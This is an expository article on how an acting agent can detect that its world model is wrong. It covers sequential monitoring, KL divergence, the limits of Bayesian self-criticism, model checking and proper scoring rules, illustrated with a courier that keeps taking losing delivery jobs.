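# How an acting agent can detect that its own world model is wrong

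## What it means for an agent's world model to be wrong

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Many agents plan before they act by estimating how likely each available action is to lead to different outcomes, then choosing the action with the best prospects. The part of the agent that supplies these probabilities is its world model. When the world model is wrong, the agent's plans can fail while its confidence stays high, because it computes that confidence from the same model. However, the actual outcomes of its actions can differ from the model's predictions. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed procedures that detect such differences and indicate to the agent, or the people responsible for it, when to stop relying on the model.

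### Predict, act, observe, compare

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Detecting errors requires a narrower sense, in which a world model gives probabilities for the agent's next observation, given the action it takes and the history of all its past observations and actions. The agent uses the model to predict the result of each candidate action, then carries one out. The environment changes and yields a new observation, which the agent adds to the history and can compare with the prediction.

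An agent may have such a model even if nobody built one into it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals in a fixed, fully observable environment. They proved that any such agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities approximately, and that the approximation must improve as the goals get longer or the agent fails less often.

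Some recent designs explicitly compare predictions with outcomes. In *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), a language model maintains a Python program that predicts the effect of every legal action. After each step, the surrounding software checks the prediction for the executed action and prompts the model to revise the program if the outcome contradicts it. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026), designed for the interactive puzzles of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, abandons its current plan when it finds a mismatch and briefly collects related counterexamples.

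A monitor is a procedure that compares predictions with outcomes as they arrive and may raise an alarm. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, treat monitoring as hypothesis testing. The claim under test, called the null hypothesis, is that the world model is correct, or correct within a stated tolerance, and raising the alarm means rejecting that claim. An alarm raised when the claim is true is a false alarm. Kurečka and colleagues require the probability of ever raising one, however long the run, to be at most a chosen level α, for instance 5%. If the claim is false, the monitor is judged by its detection delay, which is the number of outcomes between the model becoming wrong and the alarm, counted from the first outcome if the model was wrong from the start. It is easy to do well on either measure alone, since a monitor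 that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, and one that always raises it at the first outcome has almost no delay.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

A weather forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has not made a mistake if it rains. To define a mistake, we have to distinguish several kinds of uncertainty. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses the terms risk, ambiguity and misspecification, which Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci proposed as a set in 2016.

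Risk is chance within a single model taken as given. Someone who draws from an urn known to hold 30 red balls and 60 black ones cannot tell which colour will come up but knows the odds. Ambiguity is ignorance about which model in a set is right, assuming that one of them is. The standard example is an urn Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The number of black balls can be anything from 0 to 60, so there are 61 possible urns, and enough draws with replacement will identify the real one.

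Misspecification means that the truth lies outside the set of possibilities being considered. Suppose somebody has secretly swapped ten of the red balls for yellow ones, so that none of the 61 urns matches the real one. More draws will still favour whichever urn fits least badly, but a person who considers only those 61 will never find the truth, however many balls they draw. Similarly, an agent that handles risk by planning and ambiguity by learning can still be unable to deal with a world that its model leaves out.

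Taken strictly, this definition makes nearly every model anyone has used wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Their decision maker treats all available models as simplifications, and they cite the statistician George Box, who held that since all models are wrong, a scientist "must be alert to what is importantly wrong". Kurečka and colleagues argue that a model learned from finite data is almost certain to be slightly off, so nothing new is learned by testing whether it is exactly right. They instead test a robust model, which gives a set of admissible probabilities for each outcome rather than a single number.

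Their running example is an agent that walks along a line of cells. In the original model, a move succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. The robust model allows any success probability from 0.65 to 0.85. In the real environment, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. Both probabilities fall outside the allowed range, so the robust model is wrong too. If the wind were half as strong, both would fall within the range, and a monitor should not raise an alarm.

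### When and where the error lies

Some models are wrong from the start, usually because their builders had to simplify. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives the example of a central bank with a set of models of the economy, none of which perfectly describes the process that generates output and inflation. This kind of error shows in the data from the first day, and the monitor needs only enough outcomes to detect it.

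Other models are right at first and become wrong when the world changes. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory points out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that physical systems keep changing while a training set stays fixed. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate the problem with a maze in their reinforcement learning textbook, in a passage reproduced in the course sheet *Worksheet 9* (2019). An agent spends 1,000 steps learning a route to the goal, and then a barrier moves and blocks that route. A monitor must not let the model's long record of good predictions before the change outweigh its recent failures.

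A model can also be wrong only about situations the agent has never visited. In Sutton and Barto's companion maze, a shorter route opens after 3,000 steps while the old one stays open. An agent that keeps to the old route observes exactly what its model predicts. *Think Once, Act Fast* warns of a similar problem, in which an agent skips an action because it wrongly predicts failure, and so never observes an outcome that could correct the prediction. A wrong prediction of success is discovered sooner, because the agent tries the action and fails, but that first failure may do serious damage. The Shanghai team notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in the training data. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is consistent with this, since an agent can perform well on its goals while its model has large relative errors on rare transitions.

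A monitor cannot rule out model errors in parts of the environment the agent has not visited. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) write in *Alignment Monitoring* that, without assumptions about the environment, the record supports conclusions about how well the model has predicted so far, but few about how well it matches the environment as a whole.

### One surprise and many

In the part of the world that the agent visits, a single surprising outcome is usually weak evidence that its model is wrong. Ronald Fisher argued in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), as quoted by the mathematics archive MacTutor, that no isolated experiment can suffice, because the "one chance in a million" will occur about as often as it should. An agent that acts thousands of times will see many outcomes to which its model correctly assigns a low probability.

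Current language models do not always allow for this. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested models on 256 simulated tasks, each with two tools and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, so one more outcome could not reverse the ranking. A model first wrote a lesson from a run in which the better tool had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model, given the log and the lesson, then chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Much of the effect came from tasks whose log did not state that failures were independent. In those tasks, choosing the worse tool is easier to defend, since a recent failure could mean that the better tool has just broken.

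An agent can also make the opposite mistake and attribute every failure to bad luck. Lanzani models both kinds of agent. A demanding agent treats a few early failures as a statistician would treat a long run of them, while a lenient agent attributes too much unexplained evidence to sampling variability. An agent needs a rule for how strongly a surprising outcome counts against its model. Improbability alone can't provide one, because any particular sequence of 100 coin flips has a probability of about one in 10³⁰ even if the coin is fair. An outcome counts against a model only if some rival model makes it more probable.

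The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observed outcome favors a rival model over the agent's own. It is the outcome's probability under the rival divided by its probability under the agent's model. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents it as the natural measure of evidence for one fully specified hypothesis against another. Suppose the agent's model is that a coin is fair, and the rival is that it lands heads with probability 0.6. Each head then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the flips are independent, the ratios multiply. Six heads in 10 flips give a total of about 1.2, which is very weak evidence, but 60 heads in 100 flips give about 7.5, and 600 in 1,000 give about 560 million. The evidence grows even though the share of heads stays the same and no single flip is strong evidence.

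Because products are awkward to follow, one usually adds up logarithms. If the coin really does land heads with probability 0.6, the average gain per flip, in natural logarithms, is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the true distribution to the model's. For a true distribution p and a model q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it determines how fast evidence against a wrong model can accumulate. That rate depends strongly on the size of the error. If the true probability of heads and the rival's had both been 0.7, the bias would have been twice as large and the average gain four times as large, at 0.082 per flip.

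In practice the monitor doesn't know the true distribution, so it has to compare the model with an imperfect rival. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that the long-run average gain in evidence against the model is then the divergence from the truth to the model minus the divergence from the truth to the rival. If the coin's true probability is 0.7 and the rival predicts 0.6, the gain is 0.061 per flip, so evidence against the model still accumulates, but more slowly. If the true probability is 0.54, the gain is about −0.004. The evidence then increasingly favours the model even though it is wrong, because the rival's 0.6 is further from the truth than the model's 0.5.

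A single outcome proves a world model wrong only if the model gave that outcome probability zero. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, and Kurečka and colleagues note that a monitor can raise the alarm at once. The world model in *OPINE-World* is a program that makes one definite prediction per action, so the agent can reasonably drop its plan at the first mismatch. Most of the difficulty in monitoring comes from models that give several outcomes a nonzero probability.

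KL divergence can also be used to define misspecification exactly. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose world model has adjustable parameters, and call the model misspecified if no setting of the parameters matches the true process or comes arbitrarily close to it. Their practical criterion is whether, for some action, the divergence from the truth stays above zero at every setting. This can miss a misspecified model when different actions need different settings. In the windy line example, suppose the model's only parameter is a success rate shared by both directions. Setting it to 0.95 makes the model correct for moves to the right, and setting it to 0.55 makes it correct for moves to the left, so neither action meets the criterion, even though no single setting is correct for both.

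### The courier

Customers offer a courier agent one delivery job after another. Its world model gives each job a 0.9 probability of success, independent of the others. The courier earns 1 for each success and loses 6 for each failure, so it expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 per job and accepts every offer. The true probability of success is 0.8, so the courier actually loses 0.4 per job on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4), but given what it believes, it is right to keep accepting jobs.

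The courier breaks even at a success rate of 6/7, or about 0.857, which gives Box's phrase a definite meaning here. If the true rate were 0.88, the model would be wrong, but the courier would still earn an average of 0.16 per job by accepting. If the true rate were 0.8, the error would lead the courier to accept jobs at an average loss.

The error is misspecification because the courier treats the success rate as fixed at 0.9, so the only world it considers possible is not the true one. A courier that started with an unknown rate and estimated it from experience would face only ambiguity, and could learn that the rate is 0.8. But if that courier assumed a constant rate when success depends on the rain, no estimate of the rate would make its model true. The fixed 0.9 represents such errors in the example while keeping the arithmetic short.

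Language models have behaved much like the courier. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models sequences of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for a success and charged $1 for a failure, chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. Every model tested overestimated its chances and kept doing so after seeing its own failures, although some became choosier about which contracts to accept. The models' decisions were roughly what a rational agent would have made with the same inflated estimates.

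The courier's model puts the probability of failure at 0.1, but the true probability is 0.2. The first failure is therefore only weak evidence that the model is wrong, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Two failures in ten jobs are typical at the true rate, but if the model were correct, two or more would still occur about 26% of the time. Twenty failures in 100 jobs are much stronger evidence, since that many would occur only about once in 500 runs if the model were correct. By then the courier will have lost 40 on average, where it expected to gain 30. The number of jobs it should take to notice the error depends on how low a false-alarm probability its owner requires, and it loses another 0.4 on average with each further job.

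## Why a Bayesian agent cannot doubt its whole model from within

The standard way for the courier to learn from its record is Bayesian updating. An agent starts with a set of candidate models and gives each one a weight, its prior probability, so that the weights add up to 1. After each outcome, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The new weights are the posterior probabilities.

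The rescaling discards the evidence that a monitor needs. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and the outcomes so far had a probability of 0.02 under one and 0.01 under the other. The better model ends up with two thirds of the weight. It would also have ended up with two thirds if both probabilities had been a thousand times lower, at 0.00002 and 0.00001, because the posterior depends only on their ratio. As Kruschke (2013) writes in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, the posterior shows only which of the available parameter values are "less bad" than the others. The courier's only candidate is the fixed success rate of 0.9, whose weight stays at 1 whatever happens.

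### Where the weight goes when every model is wrong

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens in the long run if no candidate is true. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of candidates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a general version, in which the weight gathers near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the approximate speed. Up to rescaling, a candidate's weight after n outcomes is

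prior weight × exp(−n × (D − D\*)),

where D is the divergence from the truth to that candidate and D\* is the smallest such divergence among all the candidates. Only the gap between D and D\* matters. The size of D\*, which measures how wrong even the best candidate is, has no effect.

Suppose the courier also considered a success rate of 0.6 and gave it the same initial weight as 0.9. The true rate is still 0.8. The divergence from the true rate is 0.044 per job for 0.9 and 0.092 for 0.6, so the weight moves towards 0.9. After 100 jobs with 20 failures, the courier is 99% certain that the rate is 0.9, even though relying on that rate causes its losses.

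The weight may never settle if two candidates are equally far from the truth. For example, an agent might consider only two possibilities for a fair coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the agent starts with equal weights, it is more than 99% certain of 0.6 whenever heads are 12 ahead, and just as certain of 0.4 whenever tails are 12 ahead. A fair coin will keep producing both leads forever. Berk gave an example of this failure to converge.

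### A forecaster who must expect to be right

These results describe the agent from the viewpoint of an outsider who knows the truth. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid asks what such an agent must believe about its own accuracy. He considers a weather forecaster who predicts each day what the next day's weather will be, knowing how all earlier predictions turned out. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can combine bets at those odds to guarantee the forecaster a loss. Such a forecaster has, at least implicitly, a joint probability distribution over everything that might be observed, and each forecast is a conditional probability given the history so far.

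Every evening the forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. By definition, the forecaster gives a probability of one half to a temperature above that median, whatever has happened before, including which earlier temperatures exceeded their medians. The forecaster must therefore treat the events "above my median" as independent flips of a fair coin.

Suppose that 80 of the first 100 temperatures exceed their medians. Under the forecaster's own distribution, the probability of 80 or more was about one in 1.8 billion. The forecaster's probability that tomorrow's temperature will exceed tomorrow's median is still one half. The forecaster may have raised the medians in response to the warm days, but if temperatures keep exceeding the new medians, a coherent forecaster must still, in Dawid's words, "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated".

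The argument depends on the daily feedback. Someone who guesses the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, and sees no answers until the end, can coherently suspect that all the guesses err in the same direction. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) confirms that coherent assessors who learn every earlier outcome always expect to be calibrated, whereas those without feedback expect it only under further conditions. An acting agent that observes the result of each action gets feedback as the forecaster does.

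Dawid's theorem extends the median example to all forecasts. It applies to any rule that selects days using only information available the day before, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days after rain". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the difference between the average forecast for those days and the share of them on which the event occurs will shrink to zero.

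In the proof, each day's error is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast. Given everything known the day before, its expected value is zero. Dawid divides the error on the kth selected day by k and adds up the results. The variance of the kth term is at most 1/(4k²), so the variance of the sum never exceeds π²/24. A standard convergence theorem then implies that the sum converges to a finite value with probability one, so the average error converges to zero. Every expectation in this argument comes from the forecaster's own distribution. The theorem therefore shows that the forecaster must believe its average error will converge to zero, but doesn't guarantee that the actual weather will bear this out.

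Dawid shows that a forecaster who recalibrates forecasts to match their past record is incoherent. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, and the forecaster decides to say 20% whenever the calculation gives 30%. The forecaster already knew this record when calculating the latest 30%, so the correction would give one event two probabilities on the same information. For the same reason, the courier cannot change 0.9 to 0.8 because of its failures, unless its distribution provided for that change from the start.

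Dawid considered this a serious problem for coherence as a standard of rationality. He accepted a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids assigning probability zero to anything that might really happen. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet coherence requires them to assign probability zero to their own lasting miscalibration. He concluded that forecasters should treat their distributions as tentatively as a computer program for medical diagnosis, which its users modify or discard once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. Changing a distribution in this way is incoherent, and he acknowledged that it is not guaranteed to improve later forecasts.

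Joseph Kadane defended coherence in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. He called it a very mild requirement, since even a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. No finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite limit, and a full joint distribution already specifies how to respond to every possible record. He added that no human being could write down such a distribution. That point applies less to an artificial agent, because its world model does give a probability for the next observation after every history. If the agent only conditions on what it observes, it has no other probabilities to use.

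### Sequences on which every forecaster fails

Dawid left open whether some special distribution could avoid the conflict by being calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. He imagined weather that depends on the forecast in such a way that no forecast matches the resulting frequency of rain. When the forecast probability of rain is x, it rains with probability x + ½ if x is at most one half, and with probability 1 − x if x is above one half. So it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, and on 10% of the days with a 90% forecast.

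Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simpler adversary, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. Forecasts below one half are then wrong by at least 0.5 on average, and so are the rest. Choosing at random among forecasting methods does not help the forecaster if the adversary sees the probability announced each day, although a randomising forecaster can win some variants of the game.

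Real weather does not respond to forecasts, but whether these adversaries are mere curiosities depends on how rarity is defined. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that the sequences on which every computable system fails, which are among the most troublesome, must still be rare in one sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot proved that these sequences are typical in another sense.

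His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a string of 0s and 1s, each adding as many digits as they like. The second player wants the forecaster to be miscalibrated on the resulting infinite sequence. On each turn she adds the digits that the adversary would choose, until the forecaster's average error exceeds 0.25 in size, either on the days with forecasts below one half or on the others. The first player can reduce the average error, but the second player can always push it back above 0.25, so she is certain to win. Mathematicians call a set of sequences "meagre", and treat it as negligibly small, when the second player has a winning strategy for avoiding it. The sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set.

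Belot's theorem undermines the idea that a forecaster's certainty reflects how few sequences could prove it wrong. It doesn't show that an agent will probably be miscalibrated, because a meagre set can still have a high probability. For example, the sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one.

### Is the certainty arrogant?

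In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that such results count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. People can sensibly adopt a method while thinking it may never lead them to the truth, but a Bayesian cannot, even on problems where failure is typical in the topological sense. One of Belot's examples is deciding whether a sequence of digits is periodic. An agent that never lets finite evidence settle the question for good will change its verdict infinitely often on typical sequences, yet it must give that outcome probability zero. Belot rejects the defence that these sequences are far-fetched sceptical scenarios, on the grounds that observation eventually rules out every false sequence.

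The philosopher Adam Elga replied that the argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians require only the corresponding rule for finite lists, and they can be humble. Suppose an agent gives a probability of one half to the claim that a certain machine will never fail. The agent considers every day equally likely to be the day it fails, and gives each day probability zero. However many days pass without a failure, the agent's probability that the machine will never fail remains one half. If the machine never fails, the agent will never find out, and the agent gives this outcome a probability of one half. Countable additivity rules this out because the daily probabilities would have to add up to one half. Late failures would therefore become less and less probable,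 and as days passed without a failure, the agent would approach certainty that the machine never fails.

*Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* later strengthened Belot's argument and then extended Elga's reply. *Pride and Probability* (2024) examined for which learning problems success is untypical in Belot's sense. Elga's reply meets the charge that Bayesians must be certain of success in the infinite long run, but it does little for an agent that has to stop in time. The courier's calculations for 100 jobs use only the finite rule, and under that rule the courier must still give the next job a 0.9 probability of success after any number of failures. Dawid had suggested that dropping countable additivity would not change his general conclusion.

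### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi compare the statistician to an employer who cannot fully trust an employee. The employee is an idealised Bayesian agent that is certain one of its candidate models is exactly true and can learn only by updating. The employer knows that all the candidates are false and has to find out whether the errors matter. In their view, the employer must check the model by a method outside Bayesian updating.

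Their preferred method is the posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets, and compares these with the real one. In a study of American voters, Gelman and colleagues began with a model in which income had the same effect on the vote in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted model showed that the effect was weaker in rich states than in poor ones, so they let the effect vary by state. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. For the courier, such a check would show 20 or more failures in 100 jobs in about one run in 500, the figure given earlier. This figure comes from the courier's own model, but updating does not use it.

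Gelman and Shalizi recommend such checks partly because they need no rival model. Physicists knew around 1900 that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. This conflicts less than it seems to with the principle that an outcome counts against a model only if some rival makes it more probable. Somebody has to choose which feature of the data to compare, and that choice determines which rivals the check is sensitive to. Counting a courier's failures makes the check sensitive to rivals with a lower success rate. It would not detect that the failures all came on rainy days if there were no more of them than expected.

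Kruschke's main objection is that the analyst chooses which feature to check. He generated 50 data points from a curve with a few outliers and fitted a straight line to them. The bend was obvious, but a reasonable measure of curvature gave a p-value of 0.116, far too high to reject the line. (A p-value is the probability, if the model is correct, of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one.) An analyst could try other measures until one gave a low p-value, or stop at the first in order to keep the line. Kruschke recommends adding the suspected curve to the model and estimating it by Bayesian methods. This gave a curvature estimate of 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, well above zero. He agrees that checking matters, but argues that it should end with Bayesian estimation in a larger model. He also suggests that noticing a pattern in a graph may itself be a form of Bayesian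 inference in the brain.

Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder took a position between the two in the same journal discussion. They agreed that inference involves more than the posterior, but kept Bayesian confirmation as its central method. Their "humble" Bayesian also asks whether conclusions drawn within the model can support conclusions about the real world.

Kruschke's demonstration is a good argument for expanding the model once someone suspects a curve, but it is less useful for an agent that acts alone. In his example, a person looked at the graph and thought of the missing term. If the agent's set of models contains no curve and nobody is looking at the graph, some other procedure has to detect the misfit before the model can be expanded.

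### Reserving weight for "none of the above"

An agent can't keep the whole process Bayesian just by setting aside prior weight for the hypothesis that all its models are wrong, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. To update that weight, the agent must know how probable the catch-all makes each outcome, and "something else is true" doesn't determine those probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if one could calculate them, including the catch-all would generally change the results substantially.

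The result depends on what the catch-all predicts. Suppose the courier gives a weight of 0.99 to its 0.9 model and 0.01 to a catch-all that gives every job a 0.5 probability of success. If 20 of 100 jobs then fail, the catch-all has predicted this record far worse than the 0.9 model, and its weight falls to about four in a billion. The courier has become more certain of a false model because the alternative was worse. The catch-all cannot give a high probability to both success and failure, because the two must add up to 1.

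A better catch-all treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely in advance. Its weight rises from 1% to about 8% after 100 jobs with 20 failures, and to about 84% after 200 jobs with 40 failures. As its weight grows, the courier's overall estimate of the success rate falls. If failures occur at their true average rate, the estimate drops below the break-even point of 6/7 after a little more than 150 jobs, and the courier starts to decline offers. By then it has lost about 60.

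This works, but only because the catch-all has become an ordinary model with an unknown success rate. The agent has exchanged misspecification for ambiguity. If success depends on the rain, both of its models are wrong, and the agent again cannot express the possibility that all its models are false. It could add models that include the weather, but any list of models with definite probabilities has the same limit.

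Sylvia Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed another approach, open-minded Bayesianism, in 2016. They represent the catch-all with a set of probability assignments rather than a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, the agent separates it from the catch-all and gives it a share of the weight, while keeping the ratios among the older hypotheses unchanged. This second updating rule lets the agent coherently accept a model it had not thought of, which conditioning alone does not allow. But while the catch-all's probabilities remain unspecified, the record cannot determine how much weight the catch-all should have, so the agent still has no signal for when to look for a new theory.

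That signal has to come from a rule outside the updating, although the rule may run on the same computer and use the agent's own probabilities. Its designer must decide which discrepancy or rival to look for, how much evidence is enough, and what the agent will do then. Dawid thought that a very improbable result must cast doubt on a distribution, at least if one chose the result in advance, but he found no clear logical principles for the details. The courier could stop accepting jobs if 20 or more of the first 100 fail. It would not need a better model to do this, because declining a job requires no forecast.

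## Scoring predictions against outcomes

Counting failures works for the courier because its model gives every job the same probability of success. Most world models give a different probability each time, so twenty failures mean little without the probability the model gave each one. A scoring rule puts all the forecasts on one scale by assigning each a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. The average penalty measures how well the model has predicted.

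### Three scoring rules

Suppose a model gives an event the probability q, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error, (q − x)². The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln r, where r is the probability the model gave to what happened. The spherical score is −r/√(q² + (1 − q)²). Lower is better for all three, although some papers, including *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), reverse the signs.

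These rules are strictly proper, which means that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the true probability, and higher for any other forecast. If the event's true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero exactly when q = p. The expected log score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), so the score falls until q reaches p and then rises. The difference between the expected score and its minimum is the KL divergence from the truth to the forecast.

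The courier forecasts 0.9 for every job, which gives it these scores:

| Score | After a success | After a failure | Average if the true rate is 0.9 | Average if the true rate is 0.8 | Average for a forecast of 0.8 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Log | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| Spherical | −0.994 | −0.110 | −0.906 | −0.817 | −0.825 |

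Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. At a true rate of 0.8, the average absolute error |q − x| is 0.26 for the courier's forecast of 0.9 but 0.32 for the correct forecast of 0.8, so a monitor using this penalty would rate the false model as better. Counting how often the forecast is on the right side of one half is proper, but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.9 and 0.8 get the same result on every job.

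The choice between the Brier and log scores matters most for rare events. Suppose a model gives a breakdown a probability of one in 10,000, but breakdowns happen once in 100 trips. This error adds about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, a hundredth of what the courier's error adds. It adds 0.036 to the expected log score, nearly as much as the courier's 0.044. The log score is therefore better at detecting dangers that a model underestimates, but it has no upper limit, and one outcome that the model gave zero probability makes the average permanently infinite. Many statistical guarantees require a bounded score. Choe and Ramdas suggest replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, which makes the log score improper but keeps their guarantees valid.

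### Splitting the Brier score

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) splits the Brier score, an average over all forecasts, into the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. It sorts the days of a weather record into bins, one for each forecast value. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain in its bin. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather within the bins.

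Refinement can be divided again. The variance of all the outcomes taken together, usually called uncertainty, is the same for every forecaster. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is large when the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution, which gives

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

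In Foster and Hart's example, it rains every other day, so uncertainty is 0.25. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, which gives a calibration term of 0, a resolution of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0. Another says 50% every day and is also calibrated, but has no resolution and scores 0.25. A third says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones. This forecaster is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, much better than the forecaster who always says 50%. The courier's 100 jobs, 20 of which failed, give a calibration term of 0.01, no resolution and an uncertainty of 0.16.

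### Telling a wrong model from a hard environment

The courier's wrong model has a Brier score of 0.17, while a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.25. A monitor that raised an alarm at a fixed score would flag the correct model before the wrong one, so it needs a baseline to compare the score with.

One option is to compare the observed score with the score expected if the model were correct. For events given probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected average Brier score is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The calzone documentation page *Spiegelhalter's Z-test* also gives the variance of the average score, so one can calculate how many standard deviations separate the observed score from the expected one. For the courier's model, the expected score over 100 jobs is 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.024, so a score of 0.17 is 3.3 standard deviations too high. Under the usual normal approximation,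 a correct model would score at least this high about once in 2,300 runs. The exact figure is once in 500, so the approximation overstates the evidence against the model here.

This comparison can miss errors. A forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so it can never score worse than expected. Errors can also cancel out. If the courier forecast 0.9 for every job, but half the jobs succeeded with probability 0.8 and the other half always succeeded, every forecast would be wrong. The Brier score would still average 0.09, which is exactly the expected score.

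The alternative is to score a reference model on the same outcomes and take the difference, which largely cancels the effect of the environment's difficulty. With the log score, the difference is the log-likelihood ratio between the two models. With the Brier score and a reference that always forecasts 0.8, each failure adds 0.17 more to the courier's model's score than to the reference's, and each success adds 0.03 less. The average difference is 0.01 against the courier's model if the true rate is 0.8, and 0.01 in its favour if the rate is 0.9. The sign changes at 0.85, close to the courier's break-even rate of 6/7. A poor reference is much less useful. One that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25, which the courier's losing model easily beats.

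A scoring rule can also be built from the decision that depends on the forecast. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, set the penalty to the agent's loss from the action that would be best if its forecast were right. This rule is always proper. The courier accepts if its forecast is above 6/7, with a penalty of −1 for a success and 6 for a failure, and declines if its forecast is lower, with a penalty of 0. At a true rate of 0.8, the courier's forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.4, compared with 0 for the correct forecast. At a true rate of 0.88, the courier would accept with either its own forecast or the correct one, so the error adds no penalty. Harmless errors therefore go unpenalized, but the agent also gets no warning when one is about to become harmful.

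### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Hart's decision-based rule shows why calibration is useful. They prove that a forecaster who is calibrated in the Brier sense is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. An agent that acts on such forecasts could not have done noticeably better by always taking the same different action whenever it saw a particular forecast. But calibration is a weak test of whether the agent understands its environment.

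Dawid, who proved that coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated, gives the example of a forecaster who assumes independent trials with an unknown success rate. After r successes in n trials, this forecaster gives the next trial a success probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the overall success rate is stable, the forecasts settle on it and end up calibrated, even if the trials are not independent. Suppose the courier forecasts this way, but its jobs form a Markov chain, in which a job succeeds with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.4 after a failure. Overall, 80% of jobs succeed, so the forecasts settle at 0.8. The error appears only when one selects jobs by what came before, as Dawid suggests, for instance those that follow a success. A model with the chain's true probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.12 instead of 0.16, entirely through better resolution. A courier that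 forecast 0.8 for every job would decline them all, even though those after a success earn 0.3 on average.

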